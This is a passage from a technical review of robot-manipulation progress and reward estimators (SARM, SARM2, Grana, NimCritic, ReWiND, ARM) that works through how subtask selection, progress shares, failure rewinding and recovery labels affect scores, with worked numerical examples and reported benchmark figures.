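where the local time τ runs from 0 at the start of the subtask to 1 at its end. In the five-subtask protocol, grabbing the shirt has a share of 5%, moving it 5%, flattening it 25%, folding it 55% and putting it away 10%. A fully flattened shirt therefore always gets 0.35. The shares in the eight-subtask protocol also put the flattened shirt at 0.35, although they come from different recordings.

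The same method applies to the two drawer demonstrations from the previous section. In A, the three subtasks take 10, 20 and 10 seconds, or 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 of the recording. In B, they take 30, 20 and 10 seconds, or 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. The average shares are 0.375, 0.417 and 0.208.

| Moment | Elapsed time, A | Elapsed time, B | SARM label, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| halfway through opening | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
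| drawer open | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| halfway through placing | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| block in drawer | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| drawer shut, block inside | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each SARM label is the average of the two elapsed-time labels. Both demonstrations now have the same label at the open drawer, so the variance of 0.016 disappears. The false drop from 0.44 to 0.375 as the drawer finishes opening also disappears, because the frames just before the boundary have labels just below 0.375 in both recordings.

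The labels do not jump at a boundary. At the end of subtask k, τ is 1 and the label is P(k − 1) + share(k), which equals P(k). At the start of the next subtask, τ is 0 and the label is again P(k). The slope, however, can change, because it equals the subtask's share divided by its duration in that recording:

| Rise per second | Opening | Placing | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0375 | 0.0208 | 0.0208 |
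| B | 0.0125 | 0.0208 | 0.0208 |

Once the drawer is open, the curve becomes flatter in A and steeper in B. It doesn't bend at the second boundary, because placing took exactly twice as long as closing in both demonstrations. The bends at the first boundary are not errors, because operator A opened the drawer three times as fast as operator B, so progress should rise three times as fast while A is opening it.

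Within a subtask, the label still measures elapsed time. If operator B had tugged at a stuck drawer for the first 20 of the 30 seconds, the label would have risen to 0.25 with the drawer still shut. Such an error cannot exceed the subtask's share of the scale, and it is gone by the next boundary. This limit helps less when the share is large. Folding takes up 55% of the scale in the five-subtask protocol, which is one reason to split it into five shorter steps, as the eight-subtask protocol does.

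### The SARM classifier and progress head

SARM uses two networks of the same design, one after the other. Both receive the first image of the recording, eight recent images taken a second apart, and the robot's joint positions. One network, the subtask classifier, gives each subtask a probability, and SARM selects the most probable. The other, the progress head, receives this selection as an additional input and estimates the local progress p, for which the local time τ serves as the training label. The final score is

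P(k − 1) + share(k) × p

with k now the selected subtask. Separate output layers for the two annotation protocols let one model learn from both sets of demonstrations.

Because the classifier selects a single subtask, the estimator does not average across subtasks. When the gripper is on the handle of a half-open drawer, a local progress of 0.5 gives a score of 0.19 if the classifier selects opening and 0.90 if it selects closing.

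Although the labels meet at each boundary, the network's outputs may not. When the classifier switches from subtask k to the next at the right moment, the score changes by

share(k) × (1 − p before) + share(k + 1) × (p after)

If the local progress is only 0.9 when the drawer is open and starts at 0.05 for the block, the score jumps from 0.338 to 0.396. An accurate progress head would remove this jump, but the DrS formula produces a step no matter how good the discriminators are.

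### Action primitives instead of subtasks

SARM needs new annotations and a new classifier for every task. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues built *SARM2* around action primitives, types of movement such as pulling, placing and pouring. They had noticed in more than 10,000 hours of annotated recordings that nearly all tasks consist of a fairly small set of recurring actions. From 200 hours of recordings of 100 tasks, they identified 21 primitives that account for over 90% of the recorded time. A null class covers rare actions and resets, and is the fallback when the model is uncertain. The selector's training set contains three hours of each class, 66 hours in all.

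The selector receives six frames, taken one second apart, from each of three cameras, along with the robot's joint state. It assigns a probability to each of the 22 classes. A separate network computes the score from the same image embeddings, the first frame of the recording, the joint state, the task name and the predicted primitive.

The last part of this network consists of ten experts, small networks that each compute a score from the same features. A gate decides which experts to use and how much weight each one gets. SARM2 has eight gates, one for each group of primitives with similar motions, and the predicted primitive determines which gate is active. The active gate selects two experts, and the output is their weighted sum:

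score = g₁E₁ + g₂E₂

For example, pulling and picking up belong to one group, and placing and pouring belong to another. All the gates draw on the same ten experts, so different groups can share what an expert has learned. With a single gate and no primitive selector, the model relied on a few experts. On a scale where 0 means equal use and 1 means the model always uses the same two experts, concentration was 0.87 for that version and 0.10 for the full model.

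A change in the gate's weights can change the score even if the image barely changes. Suppose two experts output −0.70 and −0.50. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a score of −0.66, while weights of 0.3 and 0.7 give −0.56, a jump of 0.10. No formula makes the two sets of weights match at a boundary, so the network has to learn a continuous curve from the labels.

Gates also don't always change at subtask boundaries. In the drawer task, pulling the drawer open and picking up the block are in the same group, so the gate stays the same between them. It changes in the middle of the second subtask, when the robot switches from picking up the block to placing it.

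A primitive describes the type of action, not its position in the task. When a robot clears plates from a table, it alternates between picking up and placing many times, and neither label shows how many plates are left. The drawer task may be harder still. Chen and colleagues say they can compress the vocabulary because pulling and pushing, which are opposites, rarely occur in the same task, and their published groups contain pulling but not pushing. If the two share a class, opening and closing the drawer get the same label, and the rest of the network would have to distinguish them by the direction of movement or by whether the block is on the table.

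### Remaining time at a boundary

SARM2 predicts remaining time as a fraction of each recording's length instead of using SARM's subtask shares. The slope of these labels does not change at a subtask boundary, but the same state can get different labels in different recordings. The open drawer is labeled −0.75 in recording A and −0.5 in recording B, whereas SARM labels it 0.375 in both.

The predicted primitive can't resolve this conflict, because both robots have just been pulling. The six seconds of context might, because if the drawers open at a steady rate, drawer A moves 60% of its full distance in that time and drawer B only 20%. But a network that used this difference would again score the slower robot higher. A network that didn't use it would output the average, −0.625, as a whole-task estimator would. Knowing the primitive can help the network interpret the current movement, but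 it does not give a subtask boundary a fixed value.

### How often SARM2 identifies the right primitive

On held-out recordings of ten tasks, the selector was right at 85.22% of timesteps. Accuracy was above 96% for folding T-shirts and shorts, wrapping headphones and cleaning a whiteboard. It was 91% for sweeping up paper, 89% for putting plates in a bin, and 79% for both unplugging cables and putting plates in a dish rack. Accuracy was lowest for setting a table, at 71%, and putting away an umbrella, at 58%.

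These figures do not show how many errors occur near boundaries. In a 90-second recording, 98.27% accuracy on T-shirts means about 1.6 seconds of errors, which could all come from switching slightly early or late. The 57.74% accuracy on umbrellas means about 38 seconds of errors, so the selector must also be wrong well inside some actions. The selector may tend to switch late, because four of the six frames still show the previous action a little over one second after the boundary.

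Chen and colleagues report no table of which primitives the selector confuses. The two plate tasks differ mainly in whether the robot places the plate in a bin or inserts it into a slot, and accuracy is ten percentage points lower for the slot. The selector may therefore confuse placing with inserting, although the lower accuracy could also come from the more precise movements that the dish rack requires. The two primitives belong to different groups, so confusing them would activate the wrong gate. Confusing picking up with pulling would change only the primitive that the network receives as an input, not the gate.

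### What each design costs

For each new task, SARM needs someone to define the subtasks, annotators to mark them in hundreds of demonstrations, and retraining. REDS also needs annotated demonstrations, but its text-based selector can accept new instructions. After training on door opening and on drawer opening and closing, REDS provided useful rewards for closing a door and a window without further training. SARM cannot extend to new tasks in this way because its classifier has a fixed list of subtasks.

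SARM2 doesn't require users to annotate subtask boundaries, since one selector serves all tasks and remaining-time labels come from the recordings. Before using it to improve a policy, however, Chen and colleagues annotated about 100 of the robot's own attempts per task, which took two to three hours. The vocabulary of primitives also comes from a two-armed robot at a table, and they note that a mobile robot or one with a different body would need a new set and a retrained selector. Even on the original robot, all actions outside the vocabulary share the null class, so the selector cannot mark the boundary between two such actions in a row in an unfamiliar task.

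## What a wrong choice of subtask does to the score

When a selector picks the wrong subtask, the error in the score depends on how the estimator combines that choice with local progress. Grana, a reward model from Cao and colleagues, uses a formula simple enough for us to calculate the error exactly.

### How Grana selects and scores a subtask

The user gives Grana a task description and an ordered list of subtasks as text. For a model airplane, the list includes placing a wing, inserting a screw and tightening it with a drill. The network runs twice for every score. The first run picks the unfinished subtask from the list, and the second takes that subtask's description and estimates its local progress. Both runs receive camera images from eight moments around the one being scored. When Grana scores a recording, some of these images can come from after the moment being scored.

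Cao and colleagues build Grana's network by adding small trainable layers and a progress head to Qwen3.5-4B, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. They pretrain it on 200 mostly short tasks and then adapt it to a long task with as few as 15 labeled recordings. Unlike SARM, Grana needs only a new list of subtasks when the subtasks change.

The score is (k + p)/K, as in the drawer example. Inserting the screw is the seventh of nine subtasks in the airplane task, so six are complete and a half-finished insertion scores 6.5/9. The score is 7/9 both at the end of the insertion (k = 6, p = 1) and at the start of tightening (k = 7, p = 0). The score therefore does not jump at a correct hand-off, provided that the progress head is accurate at the boundary, as SARM's is.

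### When the selector is one subtask off

The errors in this part follow from Grana's equations and are not measurements. Suppose the screw is 95% inserted, so the correct score is 6.95/9 = 0.772. The selector picks tightening instead, and the progress head still outputs 0.95. The score is then 7.95/9 = 0.883. In general, the error is

(k + 1 + p)/K − (k + p)/K = 1/K

which is a whole subtask, however far the robot has got with the current one.

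Cao and colleagues train the progress head to avoid this. If the robot is on subtask k and the selector picks subtask j, the target for local progress is

- 1 if j is earlier than k
- p if j equals k
- 0 if j is later than k

So when the selector picks tightening, the almost-inserted screw counts as no progress on that subtask. If the head meets these targets exactly, the error for a selection that is one subtask too late in the list becomes

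(k + 1 + 0)/K − (k + p)/K = (1 − p)/K

and for a selection that is one subtask too early it becomes

(k − 1 + 1)/K − (k + p)/K = −p/K

With nine subtasks and a screw that is 95% inserted, the scores are:

| Selected subtask | Score if head outputs 0.95 | Error | Score if head meets target | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.661 | −0.111 | 0.667 | −0.106 |
| 7 (correct) | 0.772 | 0 | 0.772 | 0 |
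| 8 | 0.883 | +0.111 | 0.778 | +0.006 |

The targets make the error from moving on too soon twenty times smaller, but they barely reduce the error from falling back to subtask 6. Just after the boundary, when tightening is 5% complete, staying on insertion gives an error of only 0.006, while skipping ahead to subtask 9 gives an error of 0.106. The error is therefore close to zero only when the selector confuses the two subtasks that meet at the boundary. These are also the two it is most likely to confuse there, because the scene has barely changed.

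Halfway through a subtask, picking either neighbour gives an error of half a subtask. The size of the error grows with distance. Picking a subtask m places too late gives an error of (m − p)/K, and picking one m places too early gives −(m − 1 + p)/K. To discourage distant selections, Cao and colleagues give predictions far from the target more weight during training.

The targets also change the shape of the score curve. Suppose the selector moves on to tightening when the screw is only half inserted. If the head outputs its target values, the score jumps from 6.5/9 to 7/9, stays flat until the screw is in, and is correct from then on. If the head keeps outputting insertion progress, the score jumps to 7.5/9, climbs to 8/9, and then drops by a full subtask to 7/9 as tightening begins, even though the robot has just finished the insertion.

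When a selector moves to the next subtask late, the score plateaus and then jumps by the share of the new subtask that the robot has already completed. A two-second delay causes a jump of 0.1 of a subtask if the new subtask takes 20 seconds, but 0.67 if it takes three. Smoothing can stop a selector from flickering between subtasks, but it also delays correct changes. When Cao and colleagues use the selected subtask to control a running robot, they change it only after several consecutive estimates agree. If the selector made one estimate per second and three had to agree, every correct change would come two seconds late.

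The head is not guaranteed to meet its targets. During pretraining, Cao and colleagues train it on the annotated subtask and on whole-task progress. They add wrongly selected subtasks only during adaptation, when they query the head with the model's own selections. The head therefore trains on mistakes that the selector actually makes, but a good selector provides few examples. A Grana model that has not been adapted to the task has not been trained on any wrongly selected subtasks.

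### Selection accuracy on a car-assembly task

Cao and colleagues measured selection accuracy on a red toy car assembly task that has up to ten subtasks and takes three to five minutes. They compared Grana with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and with Qwen3.5-4B before any reward training. None of the models in the table had trained on this task. Where the selector is "none", the model estimated whole-task progress directly. RMSE is in subtask units.

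| Selector | Local progress from | Selection accuracy | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | GPT-6 (whole task) | – | 1.578 |
| none | base Qwen (whole task) | – | 4.541 |
| GPT-6 | GPT-6 | 86.56% | 0.524 |
| base Qwen | base Qwen | 25.37% | 3.068 |
| Grana | Grana | 69.46% | 1.380 |
| GPT-6 | Grana | 86.56% | 0.494 |
| GPT-6 | Robometer | 86.56% | 0.624 |

Composing the score from subtasks reduced the error by two thirds for GPT-6 and by one third for base Qwen. However, base Qwen's scores remained useless because it chose the wrong subtask three quarters of the time. If progress is spread evenly over a recording, a constant guess of 5 on the ten-subtask scale has an RMSE of about 2.9, which is lower than base Qwen's error with or without composition.

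Before adaptation, Grana's main weakness on this task is choosing the subtask. Replacing its selections with GPT-6's while keeping Grana's progress head lowers the RMSE from 1.380 to 0.494, an 87% reduction in squared error. Local progress matters less, since using Grana's estimates instead of GPT-6's with the same GPT-6 selections lowers the RMSE by only 6%, from 0.524 to 0.494. These comparisons don't fully separate selection error from progress error, because GPT-6 also chooses the wrong subtask 13% of the time and no row uses the annotated subtask. They also cover only one task, with at most 30 test recordings.

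We can also estimate how far off the wrong selections were, assuming that accuracy and RMSE are averages over the same frames. Grana chose wrongly in 30.5% of cases. If those cases account for all its error, their typical size is

1.380 / √0.305 = 2.5 subtasks

Picking a neighbouring subtask causes an error of at most two subtasks, even if the local progress is as wrong as possible. Grana must therefore have sometimes picked a subtask further away, unless its local progress was also off by almost a whole subtask when it picked the right one. One explanation would be that the list has similar steps at different points, such as fastening one wheel after another. For GPT-6 the same calculation gives at most 1.4 subtasks, so its mistakes were rarer and closer to the correct subtask. The calculation does not apply to SARM2, because Chen and colleagues do not add the selected primitive's position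 to the score.

After adaptation with 15 recordings, Grana's selection accuracy rises to 94.70% and its RMSE falls to 0.394. If the remaining mistakes all involved neighbouring subtasks, were spread evenly over each subtask, and came with ideal local progress, they would produce an RMSE of only √(0.053/3) = 0.13. Most of the remaining error must therefore come from local progress or from more distant selections, but we cannot tell which from the published figures.

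For the same reason, accuracy alone is a poor guide to the score. A version of Grana without pretraining reached 93.33% accuracy after the same adaptation, but its RMSE was 0.502, slightly worse than that of the unadapted Grana with GPT-6's selections, which were right only 86.56% of the time.

With GPT-6 as the selector, each selection takes 29 seconds, and Cao and colleagues put the cost at about $20 for a recording of average length scored once per second. That may be acceptable for scoring a small set of recordings, but a robot could finish a short subtask long before the answer arrived. By comparison, a complete Grana query takes 0.16 seconds on one NVIDIA H100 processor.

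Composition also helped when the compared models had trained on the task. On airplane assembly, Cao and colleagues adapted base Qwen both to predict whole-task progress directly and to compose it from subtasks. The composed version had 17% lower RMSE with 15 recordings and 13% lower with 100. These figures include errors from its own subtask selections. The advantage shrank with more data, which suggests that a direct predictor can learn part of the task's structure from examples.

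### Equal shares and duration-based shares

With Grana's equal shares, the slope of a correct curve can vary widely. If one of ten subtasks takes 3 seconds and another takes 60, the score rises by 0.033 per second during the short one and by 0.0017 during the long one. On a plot of the whole recording, the short subtask looks like a jump and the long one almost like a plateau. A jump test with a fixed limit on the rise per second would raise false alarms.

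*Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also spaces its stages evenly, at 0, 1/K, ..., (K − 1)/K, and uses a separate estimator for progress within each stage.

The unequal slopes can affect which actions a policy imitates. When Cao and colleagues weight human demonstrations, they give an action full weight only if the score rises by more than 0.0035/K in one frame, at 30 frames per second. If a subtask is performed at an even pace, the score rises this fast only if the subtask takes less than about 9.5 seconds. Every action in the 60-second subtask would then get half weight, and every action in the 3-second subtask full weight, even if the operator performed both equally well.

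SARM avoids this by basing each subtask's share of the progress scale on its duration, but short subtasks then get very small shares. In a four-minute assembly, a 3-second screw insertion would get only 1.25% of the scale, so noise in the estimate could hide whether the robot had inserted the screw.

Unequal shares can also increase the error from a wrong selection. In the five-subtask T-shirt protocol from Chen and colleagues, flattening covers scores from 0.10 to 0.35 and folding covers 0.35 to 0.90. A shirt that is 95% flattened should score 0.34. If the selector picked folding and the progress head still output 0.95, the score would be 0.87, about 0.53 too high. With equal shares, the same mistake would add 0.20. SARM's progress head might well output a lower value for an unfolded shirt, but Chen and colleagues don't describe a rule like Grana's that would train it to do so.

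Equal shares make the score depend on how finely the user divides the task. If we split opening the drawer into gripping the handle and pulling, the score for an open drawer rises from 1/3 to 2/4. With duration-based shares, the score would stay the same, because the shares of the two new steps add up to the old one. Cao and colleagues accept this dependence and define progress relative to the procedure that the user supplies. Liang and colleagues note that an estimator that generates its own procedure can produce a smooth score for the wrong one, so the error may not show in the curve. The same should hold when a user supplies the wrong procedure.

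Another option is to use the durations in the recording itself. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification*, present NimCritic, which first has a vision-language model divide the complete video into subtasks. A second model scores each segment separately, starting from zero. NimCritic then weights each segment by its number of frames n:

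score = (sum of n × final local progress over earlier segments + n × p for the current segment) / total frames

For the two drawer demonstrations, in which opening the drawer took 10 and 30 seconds, the three ways of assigning shares give different scores:

| Shares | Drawer open, A | Drawer open, B | Block in drawer, A | Block in drawer, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal (Grana) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
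| average duration (SARM) | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| duration in this recording (NimCritic) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The last row covers the case where NimCritic finds the right boundaries and detects that each subtask is complete. Its boundary scores then equal elapsed-time labels and again favour the slower robot. The formula also needs the total number of frames, which is unknown until the recording ends.

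In return, NimCritic's score cannot jump between segments. If the estimated local progress ends at 0.9, NimCritic carries 0.9 forward, whereas Grana's score jumps as k increases by a whole subtask. That jump makes up Grana's shortfall, but NimCritic's remains until the end of the recording. If all three drawer subtasks ended at 0.9, NimCritic would score the finished task at 0.9.

Vision-language models often misplace the boundaries between subtasks. Xu and colleagues tested three of these models on 129 recordings that averaged 3.3 subtasks and 51 seconds. They counted a boundary as correct if it fell within 5% of the typical gap between boundaries, which is under a second for an average recording. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had an F1 score of 0.41, where 1 means finding every boundary and adding no false ones. GPT-6-Sol scored 0.35. Segment overlap was much better, at 0.80 for Gemini,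 so the models often divided the task sensibly but placed the boundaries slightly too early or too late.

Suppose two subtasks take 15 seconds each and the cut between them comes 3 seconds late. The first segment then has 18 of the 30 seconds, so NimCritic's score reaches 0.6 instead of 0.5 when the first subtask is complete. The score stays at 0.6 until the cut, when 0.6 is correct. NimCritic could make many such errors and still have its rank correlation of 0.95 on these recordings, because a score that rises slightly too early and then stays flat still puts nearly all the frames in the right order.

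## Failed hand-offs and recovery

A robot can pass a subtask boundary and then lose what it gained. In the drawer task, the gripper may close on the block and lift it, so that the score starts to climb, and then the block slips out. A reasonable rule is to lower the score by the amount of work the robot must repeat. If the block lands back on the table, the robot must grasp and carry it again, but the drawer is still open, so the score should return to 1/3. The score should also return to 1/3 if the block rolls out of reach, even though the chance of success is then zero.

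Elapsed-time labels (t/T) keep rising even while a dropped block lies on the table. Excluding demonstrations with serious mistakes, as SARM did, makes this worse because the remaining recordings contain few examples where the score should fall.

### Playing demonstrations backward

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, create falling labels without recording any failures. They pick a random frame i in a successful recording of T frames, keep the video up to that point, and then append the preceding k frames in reverse order. The label climbs to i/T as usual. For the t-th reversed frame it is

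(i − t) / T

If we rewind a 30-frame drawer demonstration, recorded at one frame per second, by four frames from frame 15, the progress label rises to 0.50 as the robot carries the block, then falls through 0.47, 0.43 and 0.40 to 0.37. The reversed frames look as if the robot had put the block back on the table and let go. Zhang and colleagues rewind 80% of their training videos. In a tenth of those, they reverse only the last three frames to imitate attempts that nearly succeed.

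A rewound video shows the robot's work being undone along the same path and at the same speed, whereas a dropped block falls in a fraction of a second and may land somewhere else. Rewinding ten frames instead of four would also show the gripper pushing the drawer half shut. The label would correctly fall to 0.17, but when a robot really drops the block, the drawer stays open. Zhang and colleagues accept that some rewound videos are physically implausible but argue that this is harmless because such scenes will never occur in use. In *ARM*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) object that simple rewinding does not capture the errors that robots really make.

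Rewinding helps the estimator tell bad attempts from good ones. Zhang and colleagues collected failed, nearly successful and successful rollouts of 17 simulated tasks that were new to the estimator, and checked whether its average scores ranked them in that order. The rank correlation was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without it, although both versions scored 1.00 on the training demonstrations. The tasks were short, such as closing a door, so the test provides little evidence about hand-offs.

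### SARM with and without rewinding

Chen and colleagues use the same technique in SARM, appending up to four reversed frames to a training sequence. To test its effect, they trained a version without rewinding and evaluated both on 36 rollouts per task, of which 12 succeeded, 12 partly succeeded and 12 failed.

A fixed rule turns each progress curve into one of these three categories. A rollout counts as successful if the final score is above 0.8 and the average over the last third is above 0.6. Otherwise it counts as partly successful if its average score is at least the median for the unsuccessful rollouts, and as failed if it is lower. The classification score is then

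(number right − number wrong) / 36

With 35 right and one wrong, this gives 0.94. Putting every rollout in the same category would give −0.33. The demonstration error in the table is the mean squared error on held-out human demonstrations.

| Task | Rewinding | Demonstration error | Successes right | Partial successes right | Failures right | Classification score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt | yes | 0.009 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 0.94 |
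| T-shirt | no | 0.008 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 0.67 |
| dishes | yes | 0.013 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 0.67 |
| dishes | no | 0.013 | 12 | 7 | 8 | 0.50 |

Error on the demonstrations doesn't show the benefit of rewinding, because people who fold shirts for a dataset rarely lose progress. Chen and colleagues report that the version without rewinding overestimated progress on the robot's own attempts. The difference on T-shirts is five rollouts. If the two versions disagreed only on those five, chance alone would favour the same version all five times in about 6% of such tests. The dish-unloading result also favours rewinding, although with rewinding SARM no longer identified two of the successful rollouts.

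The classification score uses averages and the final value, so it doesn't measure how the estimate changes at the moment of failure. A curve that didn't change when the robot dropped a shirt, and then stalled, could still be classified correctly. Rewinding alone is also not enough. In the same T-shirt test by Chen and colleagues, ReWiND scored 0.50, lower than SARM without rewinding.

A short rewind also cannot teach the estimator about large losses of progress. If SARM's reversed frames are a second apart, four of them lower the label by only about 0.04 on average in a 90-second demonstration, and by less in a longer one. Only about 5% of the demonstrations are shorter than 90 seconds. To give a much lower score to a shirt that the robot has just crumpled, SARM presumably has to recognize its similarity to the crumpled shirts early in other demonstrations.

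### Adding up steps forward and back

Mao and colleagues trained ARM on 972 recordings of towel folding, including 163 that show real errors being corrected. Annotators compare two moments and label the change as advancing (+1), level (0) or regressing (−1), rather than giving numerical scores. The model receives five frames taken a second apart and predicts these labels for the intervals between them, while a second output estimates whether the task is complete. To produce a progress curve, Mao and colleagues set the score to 1 at completion and add up the predicted labels to fill in the rest.

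In the example recording, the score falls from 86.15% to 84.62% in one second. These values equal 56/65 and 55/65, which suggests that the recording contains 65 net steps forward and that each counts for 1/65. If so, the score can change by at most about 0.015 per second. This prevents jumps at subtask boundaries, but it also prevents the score from falling quickly when the robot destroys a minute's work in a second.

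The fall in the score in this example, which occurs while the robot adjusts the towel's edge before the last fold, is also debatable. Mao and colleagues call the adjustment necessary but treat it as regression because the towel briefly looks less like the finished rectangle. If the score is meant to show how much of the work is done, a necessary preparation should raise it. Measuring progress by distance to a goal image has the same problem when a necessary step increases that distance.

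### Resetting only the failed subtask

Cao and colleagues combine both kinds of information to train Grana. Annotators mark where each subtask ends and any stretch of poor execution within it. They label a stretch "suboptimal" if the robot is struggling but has lost nothing, for example when it holds a screw at the wrong angle, and "regressed" if there is a physical failure, such as dropping the screw. Everything unmarked is "nominal".

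A fixed procedure turns these marks into progress labels. In an uninterrupted attempt, a nominal second adds 20 times as much progress as a suboptimal one. In a successful insertion with five nominal and five suboptimal seconds, the nominal seconds account for about 95% of the progress. A failure sets local progress to zero but does not change the credit for completed subtasks.

Their worked example is the screw insertion in the model-airplane task, where six of nine subtasks are already complete. The first attempt lasts 8.33 seconds before the screw slips. Cao and colleagues had observed in more than 20 trials that the latest failures came just below 95% of the insertion, and that the fastest robot reached this point in about nine seconds. They therefore set the local progress just before the slip to

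0.95 × 8.33 / 9 = 0.88

The whole-task label is then (6 + 0.88)/9 = 0.764. When the screw slips, the label drops immediately to 6/9. It stays there for 19 seconds while the robot picks up the drill, brings it to the empty hole, puts it back and reaches for the screw again. These movements look purposeful but don't advance the insertion. The label reaches 7/9 once the robot retrieves the screw and inserts it.

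The table compares these labels with the totals that ARM's rule would give for the same events. The annotator decides whether the excursion with the drill counts as level or regressing, so the table shows both versions. The totals are calculated in whole seconds and are not outputs of ARM.

| Time | Event | Grana label | Total if only the slip regresses | Total if all 19 seconds regress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
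| 0 s | insertion starts | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| 8.3 s | screw about to slip | 0.764 | 8 | 8 |
| 9.3 s | screw lost | 0.667 | 7 | 7 |
| 27.3 s | robot about to recover the screw | 0.667 | 7 | −11 |
| 37.2 s | screw inserted | 0.778 | 17 | −1 |

If only the slip counts as regressing, the total falls from 8 to 7, although the robot has to start the insertion again. If all 19 seconds count, the total falls far below its starting point, as if the robot had damaged the six finished subtasks, and it is still lower after the robot completes the insertion than when the insertion began. Cao and colleagues raise both objections, arguing that accumulated changes can leave the score close to its value before the failure and that a long regression can reduce the credit for earlier subtasks.

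Mao and colleagues do not answer this question directly. The most relevant part of their method is the completion output, which ties the end of the curve to 1. This corrects the total only once per recording, so the score can still be wrong at every boundary before that. They also describe the curve in their example as free of cumulative drift, but the example is a single recording with a brief dip. LimX Dynamics, the robotics company behind ARM, advertises the method as "robust to backtracking". The example supports this claim only in that the score changes in the right direction; it does not show that the size of the change is right.

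Mao and colleagues found a mean squared error of 0.0014 for ARM and 0.0059 for SARM on 50 towel-folding recordings, and SARM's curve changes abruptly at subtask boundaries in their example. These results favour ARM on that task. But if the reference curve, like ARM, gives every second of regression the same weight, it contains the same error, and comparing the two won't reveal it.

Grana's labels also have a weakness, in that the score just before the failure, 0.88, is based on the length of the attempt and not on the position of the screw. A robot that fumbled for nine seconds and then dropped the screw on the way to the hole would get 0.95, because the quality marks change how progress is spread over a failed attempt but not the value it ends at. The score after the failure is more reliable because it doesn't depend on this estimate.

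Resetting progress to zero can also erase too much. If "fold the T-shirt" is a single subtask and the robot fails the last fold, the reset erases the progress from all the earlier folds. Splitting the folding into several subtasks limits the lost progress to the fold that failed.

The two teams disagree about whether subtask boundaries take longer to annotate than other labels. Mao and colleagues report that an annotator can label 250 samples in an eight-hour shift with ARM's three labels but only 100 with subtask boundaries. In a study by Cao and colleagues with 12 annotators and 100 recordings, marking boundaries took 1.1 minutes per minute of video, while labeling action quality took 1.4. Doing both took 1.5 minutes, only 0.1 more than labeling quality alone. The tasks and instructions differed between the two teams, which may explain the disagreement.

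### Testing whether scores fall and recover

To test whether an estimator learns about failure from their labels, Cao and colleagues retrained Robometer on them. They used two measures to compare this model with the released version and with one they trained on Robometer's original type of label.

Q-Rank is the percentage of pairs in which the better-executed moment gets the higher score. Each pair has one well-executed and one badly executed moment of the same subtask, taken from different recordings. Random scores would give a Q-Rank of 50.

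Down-Up looks at each annotated failure. It takes the last score before the failure, the lowest score in the three seconds after it begins, and the score at a later moment of good execution. The response counts as correct if the lowest score is below both of the others, by any margin. An estimator whose score never falls gets 0. Random scores do surprisingly well, because the lowest of several numbers is often lower than two others. With k scores in the three-second window, Cao and colleagues put the chance level at

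k / (k + 2)

They score the recordings about once a second, so the window holds about three scores, and the chance level is 3/5, or 60%.

| Robometer version | Airplane Q-Rank | Airplane Down-Up | Car Q-Rank | Car Down-Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as released | 69.0 | 57.9 | 44.5 | 68.5 |
| trained on original labels | 63.9 | 59.7 | 76.0 | 49.3 |
| trained on Grana's labels | 83.8 | 70.2 | 87.0 | 84.9 |
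| random scores | 50 | about 60 | 50 | about 60 |

On the airplane task, the first two versions do no better on Down-Up than random scores would. The released version does somewhat better on the car task, but its Q-Rank there is below 50, so the drops in its scores may be noise that happened to coincide with failures. Cao and colleagues report the two measures together for this reason.

Grana's labels give the best result in all four columns. The Down-Up results show a clear response to failures on the car task, but the airplane result could be luck. The airplane percentages correspond to 33, 34 and 40 out of 57, and the car percentages to 50, 36 and 62 out of 73, so the tests probably used 57 airplane failures and 73 car failures. If the failures were independent, random scores would get 40 or more out of 57 right about 8% of the time, and would almost never get 62 out of 73. With four scores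 in the window instead of three, the chance level would be 67%, and the airplane result would barely exceed it.

The Q-Rank results support the new labels on both tasks, although all the pairs draw on only 12 badly executed moments per task. Neither Q-Rank nor Down-Up tests how far a score falls, so a decrease of 0.001 after a dropped screw would satisfy Down-Up just as a full reset would.

### When a failure undoes earlier subtasks

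Grana's reset assumes that completed subtasks stay completed when a later one fails, as Cao and colleagues state. This is usually true in the airplane task, since the wing stays in place if the robot drops a screw. Picking up the screw and inserting it also form a single subtask, so dropping the screw between the two doesn't undo a completed subtask.

The assumption can fail if the user draws the boundaries differently. For example, they could divide the drawer task into opening the drawer, grasping the block, carrying it and closing the drawer. Once the robot has a secure grasp, two of the four subtasks are complete and the score is 0.50. If the block slips out while the robot is carrying it, Grana's rule resets the carrying subtask and leaves the score at 0.50. But the robot no longer holds the block, so only the opening subtask is still complete and the correct score is 0.25. The reset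 would be correct if grasping and carrying formed one subtask. The same problem would arise in SARM's dish task, where the first subtask is to grasp and lift a dish and a later one is to place it on the table, because dropping the dish in between undoes the first subtask.

Failures with deformable objects can undo much more progress. On their project page, Chen and colleagues show a failed rollout in which the robot flattens a T-shirt, almost finishes folding it, suddenly crumples it and then places it unfolded in the corner. Flattening and folding are the third and fourth of the five subtasks in their protocol. If each subtask counts equally, an almost folded shirt scores about 0.79. Grana's rule would reset the folding progress and return the score to 0.60, the value for a flat shirt. But the shirt is no longer flat, so the score should fall to 0.40.

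Grana's composition formula could produce 0.40 if the selector returned to the flattening subtask. The training labels are the obstacle, because Cao and colleagues give no rule for marking a completed subtask as undone. SARM's classifier can also return to an earlier subtask, and on SARM's scale the correct score for the crumpled shirt would be about 0.10. Chen and colleagues describe SARM's estimates as reasonable throughout this rollout, whereas ReWiND gave a high score to the unfolded shirt in the corner. Because Chen and colleagues picked the example, it shows that SARM can register such a loss but not how often it does.

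## Skipped and misordered subtasks

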